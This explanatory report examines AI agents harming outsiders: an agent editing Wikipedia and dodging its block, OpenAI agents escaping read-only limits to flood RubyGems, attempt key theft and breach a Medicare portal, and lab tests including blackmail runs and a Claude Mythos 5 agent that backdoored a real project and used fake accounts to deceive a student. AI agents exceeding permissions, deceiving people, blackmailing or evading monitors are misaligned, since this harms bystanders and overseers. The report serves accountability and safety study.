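Jacobs told 404 Media that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He has said the project began when he asked the agent whether Wikipedia had a page about a well-known bet on the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. When the agent said no, he suggested that it create one. He set up an email account for the agent and left it to work out the rest of the registration. Later he told it to write about whatever it found interesting.

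This agrees with the agent's account, in which Jacobs set the general direction and the agent chose the articles. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Jacobs controlled the agent. But he had little to gain by exaggerating his part in a project that had broken Wikipedia's rules, and he readily admitted that sending the agent there was his idea.

It is less clear how the blog posts came about. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, which is different from dictating accusations against particular editors. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* states that a human directed the agent to produce the protests, but gives no evidence. The agent had also been blogging since at least February, so it could have written about the block out of habit. Jacobs's remark was about the posts, so it is unclear whether he had anything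 to do with the earlier complaint on the talk page.

Other evidence suggests that Jacobs may have intervened in the dispute. The editor whom the agent had accused searched its code on GitHub and, according to The Wikipedian, found evidence that Jacobs had changed it between the two uses of the string. If so, he made the agent harder to stop after Wikipedia's editors had tried to stop it. The agent might have made the change itself, since OpenClaw agents can edit their own files and this one had advice for others on avoiding the string. Either way, the agent was still running days after the block, and Jacobs could have switched it off.

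Jacobs called the block an "overreaction" and objected to the string and to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. According to the agent, he said he would not have stopped it from editing without approval, because Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits. People had made the same argument for accepting MJ Rathbun's code, and in both cases it left volunteers to judge the quality.

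Jacobs also gave an interview to the journalist Bill Adair. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I was surprised how upset some people got." He described people as disoriented and frightened, and said he was trying to empathise with them.

So a named person could explain what had happened, which was never true in Shambaugh's case. But Jacobs gave his explanation to journalists, and he objected when the volunteers dealing with his agent tried to find out who was responsible for it. Wikipedia's editors controlled the site, so they could stop the agent's edits without his help, but they had no control over its posts on GitHub and Moltbook.

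### Wikipedia's rules on bots and AI text

Wikipedia's existing bot rules covered the agent reasonably well, although it argued in *The Interrogation* that it fitted no role Wikipedia had been designed for, being "Not quite a bot. Not quite a person." Wikipedia has used bots for years to do repetitive jobs such as reverting vandalism. An operator has to disclose the bot, describe its task and get approval before it starts, and remains responsible for its edits. The task of an agent that chooses its own subjects would have been hard to describe precisely, but that is a reason for the community to refuse approval, not to treat the agent as outside the rules.

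Enforcing those rules is harder. Editors had been discussing AI agents on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's main discussion forum, since mid-February, and by late March more than 36 people had posted over 140 comments in the thread. Some pointed to an existing rule against "bot-like editing", which applies whatever technology the editor uses. Others replied that editors usually recognise bots by their speed or number of edits, but an agent can work at a human pace. Editors recognised TomWikiAssist by its writing style, so an agent that wrote better might have gone unnoticed for longer.

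Editors also had rules about AI-generated text. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a speedy-deletion rule that lets administrators remove new AI-written pages without discussion if they contain obvious signs that nobody reviewed them, such as nonsensical citations, references to works that don't exist, or remarks the chatbot addressed to its user. The rule works against people who paste in a chatbot's answer without reading it, but it is less useful against an agent that checks its references. Editors eventually turned the Long Bets article into a redirect to another page.

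On 20 March, Wikipedia extended its ban on using large language models (LLMs) to write new articles to cover existing ones too. Under the broader guideline, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and the proposal had overwhelming support.

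The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate articles from other language editions into English. The community had previously been divided over AI, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a round-up in Wikipedia's own newspaper. Chaotic Enby, who proposed the guideline and blocked the agent, said that cautious optimism had been turning into "genuine worry".

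The editors blocked TomWikiAssist under the older bot rules, about two weeks before the new guideline passed. Several reports confuse this order. Tom's Guide presents the agent's removal as a result of the new ban, and Malwarebytes dates the ban to March 2025, a year too early. Chaotic Enby, whose name is Ilyas Lebleu, told Reporters' Lab that the guideline addressed growing problems with both people and agents using language models to create content. Lebleu said an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one using a language model.

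Editors mostly reacted favourably to the guideline. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, liked its simplicity, while the veteran editor David Lovett thought it wasn't strict enough. The guideline applies to AI-written text whether a person or an agent adds it. Editors can therefore remove the text without first finding out who is behind the account, but they still have to recognise that a model wrote it.

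On 19 March, the day before the guideline passed, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It was adding AI-generated text to various articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. It then stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it did not argue with anyone or name an operator.

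The contrast gives operators a reason to stay hidden. TomWikiAssist admitted it was an AI agent and named its operator, Jacobs, who then faced questions from editors and the press. HermeneuticMind's operator, if it had one, lost an account and stayed unknown. An operator who wants to be honest can apply for approval first, but TomWikiAssist had regarded that process as a slow obstacle to get around.

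In October 2026, Wikipedia's basic requirements for automated editing were still disclosure and approval. That month, Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that other agents had made edits with neither. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, attributed those edits to agents operated by OpenAI.

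## OpenAI agents that outsiders traced months later

Outside researchers had already traced other unexplained activity to OpenAI by October 2026, when the Wikimedia Foundation attributed edits to the company's agents. OpenAI had trained the models and ran the agents, so it held the instructions, the model's text and the logs, which are often split between several parties. Even so, the people who had to clean up after the agents did not learn for months whose they were.

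### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems is a service for sharing packages of code written in the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May 2026, new accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to it. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team called this "a major malicious attack" in a post reproduced in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026). RubyGems closed new registrations on 12 May, removed more than 500 packages the next day and reopened registrations on 16 May.

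Nobody knew who was responsible. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, the maintainers first announced a "DDoS attack", a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quotes Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, calling it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". The article wrongly names the target as Mensfeld's employer, the security firm Mend.io, probably because Mensfeld had written that the packages were "mostly targeting us".

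Many of the packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils such as Lambeth and Southwark. This added to the confusion, because investigators often look for an attacker by asking who stood to gain, and nobody obviously gained from collecting this information.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site. They also tried to use a then-unknown flaw in RubyGems to steal users' API keys, the secret codes that let a program act on behalf of an account holder. Someone else later found the flaw independently, and RubyGems fixed it more than two months after the attempt. It is not known whether the agents got any keys.

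### The disused wiki

The trail to OpenAI began with posts on little-used public wikis. On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) described about 18,000 such posts by AI agents. Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming site that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research tasks and were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

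*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can choose a name like that. The agents' internet addresses also did little to show who ran them, because the addresses belonged to rented cloud servers and to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and had probably cut the agents off. The better evidence came from human visitors to the wiki, which publicly logs visitors' internet addresses. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, the log showed visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI.

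Meanwhile, the wiki's administrator had been deleting the agents' pages. One agent noticed that the deletions were going in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Other agents posed as the site's moderators. Von Arx and colleagues write that OpenAI "noticed and said nothing."

OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone, though the employees' accusation was about executives. It did not say when it had found out. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

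OpenAI explained that it had classed the episode as "misalignment", meaning that a model had failed to follow its developers' intentions. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's statement, which contrasts the wiki with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had followed its usual procedure for security incidents and worked with the victim. The classification matters to outsiders because a security team normally has to tell the owner of an affected system, whereas a research team can describe a model's misbehaviour in general terms without contacting anyone.

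### What tied the packages to OpenAI

A week after the wiki report, three of its four authors published their findings about RubyGems. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages there. They based their analysis on the packages, which anyone could inspect. The agents' reasoning text would have shown more, but only OpenAI has it.

Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and it rated them as entirely AI-written. They say this suggests that agents were involved but doesn't indicate whose agents they were. The result is weak evidence of any agent's involvement, since a human attacker could have had a chatbot write the code.

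The names link the packages to OpenAI more directly. Hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names, 15 list "oai" as their author, and one gives a Gmail address beginning with "openai". What an agent says about its operator is weak evidence, as Wikipedia's editors found with TomWikiAssist, and someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have used the same names. But someone framing the company would presumably have wanted people to notice. The letters were easy to miss in names such as "oaibx0092307", and apparently nobody publicly connected them with OpenAI for four months.

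The most persuasive clue is the overlap with the wiki. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News (not the discussion forum), quotes the researchers' finding that agents on RubyGems in June were accessing 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. A coincidence is very unlikely, and an impostor would have needed to be following an obscure German wiki. However, the overlap bears most directly on a batch of 83 packages from 18 June, not on the 2,000 that had forced RubyGems to close registrations in May.

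The May packages targeted different files, mostly from British councils, so they are linked to the wiki only by similarities. The files were of a similar kind, and 1,397 packages mention a page-fetching service that the wiki agents also used heavily. Anyone can use that service, so it is much weaker evidence than the shared files. The dates also fit, because the flood of packages began on 11 May, the day of the first known attempt by OpenAI's agents to edit a public wiki.

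Willison was most convinced by the similar files and methods, because OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, calls the evidence circumstantial and notes that the researchers do too. OpenAI soon confirmed that it was involved, as the evidence had suggested.

*OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and that it would continue to investigate. Looking up a council's meeting dates is harmless, but the quoted statement does not mention the attempt to steal keys or the four days without new accounts. One of the agents had also labelled its own code a "malicious crawler".

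The confirmation also leaves it unclear how large OpenAI's part was. Constantin reports that RubyGems cannot tell who wrote the packages, so its maintainers have to rely on the researchers and on OpenAI. OpenAI has not said when it found out. MJ Rathbun's operator made some effort to stay anonymous, but these agents had put their operator's initials on hundreds of packages, and it still took outside researchers to connect them to OpenAI.

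### The Medicare portal

In Australia, OpenAI itself told the affected party, though slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

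OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September to explain what the model had done. It said it had no evidence that the model had accessed personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. That is roughly what a useful notice should contain. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days checking the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

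Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

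### How long notice took

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful comparison because notice came so much faster.

| Affected party | Act | First sign that OpenAI knew | How notice came | Delay from act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | Main flood began on 11 May | Not public | Outside researchers' report, 11 September | 123 days |
| DSE wiki | First successful edit on 24 May | Visits from OpenAI-linked addresses, 21 June | Outside researchers' report, 4 September | 103 days |
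| Services Australia | Break-in on 19 June | Internal record, by 12 August | Email from OpenAI, 10 September | 83 days |
| Hugging Face | Main attack began on 8 July | OpenAI's investigation, 19 July | Contact from OpenAI, 20 July | 12 days |

The researchers spoke to RubyGems before they published, so its maintainers may have heard a little earlier than the table shows. The wiki's administrator could see the "OpenAI" account names from the start but could not confirm them.

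Hugging Face got a quick answer partly because it detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI traced the attack internally on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July. RubyGems had also announced its attack at once but heard nothing from OpenAI, so publicity alone doesn't explain the difference.

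### Did OpenAI know about RubyGems?

Willison sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence and calls both "bad". Either OpenAI could not tell from its logs that its agents had attacked RubyGems, even after the wiki and Hugging Face cases, or it knew and decided not to contact the maintainers.

It is believable that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. In the Hugging Face case it plainly did not, because it asked the agents' victim whether its data was safe. Staff also found the Medicare breach only when they went back through old runs. Searching billions of runs is hard, particularly when an agent's task is harmless and the harm lies in how the agent carries it out.

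Other evidence suggests that OpenAI knew of its connection to RubyGems. OpenAI staff appear to have traced agents to the wiki on 21 June, three days after the last known uploads to RubyGems. The review that had found the Medicare breach by August covered an event that happened within about a day of those uploads. OpenAI also acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its 31 August reply to Representative Greg Casar. None of this proves that anyone had connected the company with RubyGems. The footnote could refer to preparations for the Hugging Face attack, which also began in May.

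Some employees may also have known but not thought to tell the people affected. This fits well with OpenAI's explanation of the wiki case, which is that staff noticed the behaviour and classed it as misalignment, and the procedure that would have led them to contact a victim never started.

The three cases probably don't share one explanation. In the wiki case, the visits and the employees' accounts make it very likely that OpenAI knew by late June and kept quiet. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may not have known for up to eight weeks, but it then took at least four more to send an email. The explanation for the RubyGems case is still an open question.

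Whether OpenAI knew matters because the remedies differ. If it knew, a legal duty to notify victims by a deadline could have helped RubyGems. The maintainers could have fixed the flaw sooner and told users to replace their keys while the risk was fresh. If OpenAI did not know, a deadline that starts on discovery would never have taken effect. RubyGems would have needed OpenAI to watch its agents more closely, or to make their traffic recognisable to the services receiving it. Other victims may also still be unaware, which is why Willison asked how many more such incidents there were.

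### Notices, promises and inquiries

By 1 October, OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). For someone like the wiki's administrator, such a direct message is more useful than a public report, which they might never see.

OpenAI also kept its promise of a disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under it, from mid-September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published four more a month later, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

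Redress has been more limited. The statement on RubyGems that Muncaster quotes contains no apology or offer to pay for the maintainers' time. Australia got more of a response to its complaint, but mostly from its own government, which set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Unlike the administrator of a disused wiki, a prime minister can also raise a grievance with Altman directly.

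Members of the US Congress tried to find out what OpenAI had known. Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company's reply to earlier questions was "insufficient", and asked how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access. A week later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to say by 24 September when it had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee opened its own examination of the Hugging Face case the same day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

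The independent review that OpenAI had already arranged could not answer these questions. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI set. According to Casar's letter, they were allowed to investigate the period from 26 June to 13 July. The known RubyGems uploads, the Medicare breach and nearly all of the wiki activity happened before then.

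No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, Nolan reports, but the European Union's AI Act may have. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. If the wiki episode qualified and OpenAI learned of it on 21 June, the 15-day deadline was 6 July. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Even a timely report to the AI Office would not by itself have informed the wiki's administrator.

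## What controlled tests show about agents harming outsiders

MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the machine that could have shown who wanted the attack on Shambaugh, and only OpenAI has its agents' full logs. In a controlled test, researchers run the agent themselves, so they have its instructions and a record of everything it did. They can also run it again with one detail changed to see what caused the behaviour. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, and in one, run by the British government, an agent acted against real people.

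### Agents that obey strangers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and access to a chat server, and the agents used real ProtonMail accounts. One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and the researchers did not try to estimate how often each failure happens.

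The agents did most of what anyone asked if it looked harmless. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent named Ash, claimed to be short of time and got it to hand over a list of 124 emails. Ash then supplied the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's mail, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The team had invented those details for the test. In ordinary use, people who email an agent's owner have not agreed to let the agent share their emails.

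An agent called Doug refused to arrange a meeting between its owner and a researcher it did not trust, but revealed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

The last of the study's eleven main cases concerns agents sharing libellous claims with one another. The first case also ended with a false accusation, which nobody in the laboratory had asked for. A researcher sent the agent Ash a made-up password and then pressed it to delete the email, which led Ash to wipe its own email set-up. The next day, at its owner's request, Ash posted a long account of what had happened on Moltbook. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the team that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list, accusing it of credential theft for having "accessed and deleted confidential information" without permission.

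The accusation was wrong. The researcher had given Ash the password and twice approved the wipe, and the email was still in the ProtonMail mailbox. The accused was software this time, but an agent could just as easily misread a person's post and publicly accuse that person. The post with the list has since disappeared, and Shapira and colleagues do not name an operator for the agent that wrote it.

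The study covered only two models and an early version of OpenClaw, so the agents' habit of waiting for instructions is limited evidence that unprompted attacks are unlikely. An agent that waits for instructions can also harm outsiders, because the instructions may come from someone other than its owner. In most of the cases described here, one stranger got an agent to do something that could have hurt another stranger.

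### When a task goes wrong

An agent with an ordinary task may contact strangers because it gets stuck. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as opening a file, and simulated a fault, such as a missing file or a dead web page. Nobody tried to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault, the agent did something the study rated medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated files or getting round access controls. Half the time it did not report this to the user, so an operator who reads only an agent's final report could miss many of these actions.

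One of the study's categories is contacting third parties without permission or a clear need. The table gives the counts for GPT-5 when it tried to fetch a file from a researcher's personal website and got a "not found" error.

| Agent framework | Cases of unrequested contact in 120 runs |
|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 65 |
| OpenAI Codex | 40 |
| Magentic-One | 8 |
| Claw Code | 0 |

The model and the task were the same each time, so the framework must account for much of the difference. Framework developers can therefore affect how often agents contact strangers. Across all seven kinds of fault, the four frameworks had a total of 192 cases in 912 runs. A language model sorted the cases, and the figures may include contact that an agent planned but did not complete.

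Jha and colleagues protected outsiders by using an email tool that only simulated sending messages and by copying the researchers' websites into the test environment, so that the agents would not bombard the real ones. They learned the need for this from a trial run in which an agent got a "not found" error on a real researcher's site. The agent guessed at other addresses on the site, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file was a safety benchmark that included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

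### Blackmail, and reports to the authorities

Shambaugh compared the attack on him with Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025. In the best-known version, a model managing email for an invented company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Anthropic tried this on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

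Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic agreed that it had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. A real inbox would rarely contain both a threat and the perfect means of blackmail, so the 96% rate is a poor guide to behaviour outside the scenario. But recognising the test does not seem to have caused the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

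The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a different risk to outsiders. The model sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities or the press without being asked. It tended to do this when it had evidence of serious misconduct by its users, access to tools such as email, and a prompt telling it to take initiative or act boldly. Anthropic wrote that the model would "frequently" take drastic action under these conditions, but gave no rate.

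Although many people would approve of a report that exposed falsified drug trials, a model can misread documents, and its email to a regulator may start an investigation of a named person who has no idea that an agent wrote it. The test used invented evidence of obvious guilt, so it could not measure how often a model would accuse an innocent person. The prompt's influence on the model's behavior in the test is also relevant to MJ Rathbun, whose SOUL.md was altered.

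### The attack on a real open-source project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack, to catch dangerous abilities early. In July 2026 it asked seven models to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

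AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task, some of them against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs and 17 of the actions to its model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. The other two actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions were steps in a single long attack by one Mythos 5 agent.

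That agent searched GitHub for anything connected with the simulated network and chose a real project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the project's name happened to match a keyword from the exercise. The two developers the agent targeted had no connection with AISI. The agent submitted a useful bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, apparently expecting the simulated network to install the result. It also emailed both developers under invented names.

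When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the first. The agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes later "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning in the part of AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

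Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), he had turned to GitHub to improve his coding portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections. The two accounts publicly told him he was mistaken, and he said their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his findings with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by them. The project's creator then rejected the change. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters reports that Demir spotted it first.

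This deception went further than in the earlier cases. Pike and Shambaugh could tell they were dealing with an AI, but Demir thought he was arguing with people. If he had backed down, his warning would have stayed on a public page, where potential employers could see what looked like two programmers correcting him.

AISI says it found no resulting harm in the real world, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. According to the technical report, a suspicious user ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. The maintainers and Demir also lost time to an experiment they had not joined.

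### Who told the people affected

AISI noticed the attack on 28 July because its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report on 4 August, it told GitHub what had happened and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with. AISI says it also contacted the other affected parties.

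AISI itself told Demir that his opponent had been an AI agent. Reuters could not reach the project's creator for comment. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts.

So the people affected learned who the operator was, which Shambaugh never did. AISI also admitted that its own choices had helped make the attack possible, including its failure to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI pointed out that agents had also gone beyond the task in runs where the instructions were correct.

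All this depended on the operator being a public body that wanted to disclose the attack. GitHub's records alone would have led to accounts under invented names.

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

In its first report, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent had called them "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were part of the exercise. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

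Like the AI Village agents, Mythos 5 worked from a summary of its earlier steps. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

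After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The model's correct answers about harm therefore poorly predicted what it would do while working.

The researchers also found that the model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. One argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use those assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" because all the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

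The evidence for this is indirect because it comes largely from the model's own text, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The maintainer in the reruns was also simulated, so a model that ignored the added evidence was, in a sense, right. That objection does not apply to the original attack, or to a similar case that Anthropic disclosed from its own testing. In that case, the prompt told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where most Python users get their software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used stolen credentials to get into a real security company's database.

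Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Automatic monitoring can fail for the same reason. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning would have led it to classify the situation as not real. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have stopped the incident.

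### How much the rates depend on the test

To see whether other models would also attack outsiders, Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each challenge, the model was first given a summary of failed attempts at the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
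| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

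Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the right-hand column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attack, and the two later OpenAI models in the table did so more often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the rise in September, after tests run before GPT-6 Astra's release.

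Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but the reason is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have helped, while AISI warned that the newer models may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be being tested, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have been less careful in the test than it would be with real people, since it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

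In Anthropic's own replica of its Python package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. The tests did not count exactly the same acts, but the gap is so large that neither test's results can be treated as a model's general rate of attacking outsiders.

Ordinary use differs even more. Most agents are not trying to hack anything, and public models come with the filters that AISI switched off. But an agent like MJ Rathbun may run for days with nobody watching, and its operator can write a prompt that no laboratory has thought to test. Tests are much better at showing what a model can do and what tends to trigger harmful behavior than at predicting how it will behave in ordinary use. Triggers include a stranger's request, a task the model cannot finish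 or an instruction to be bold.

Finding out how often agents harm outsiders would require searching the records of what they did. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own and found four, none of them new. But those transcripts came from its own testing and training, so they provide little evidence about its customers' agents and none about agents running other companies' models. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar attacks outside testing. By then, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, but nobody had publicly linked the company to the flood.

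Tests before release can also miss what triggers a behavior. Anthropic's tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave this way because none included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after the incidents.

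## What legal claim a stranger has, and against whom

To get a correction or compensation, a stranger needs a legal claim against a person or an organisation, even if there are good records of what the agent did, like those from the AISI tests. Nobody is known to have sued over the post attacking Shambaugh, so any account of how a court would treat it is a prediction. US defamation law varies from state to state, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment.

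### Whether the post is defamatory

Law professor Eugene Volokh told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that libel is roughly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant communicated the statement to someone other than the plaintiff, and usually that the defendant was at fault.

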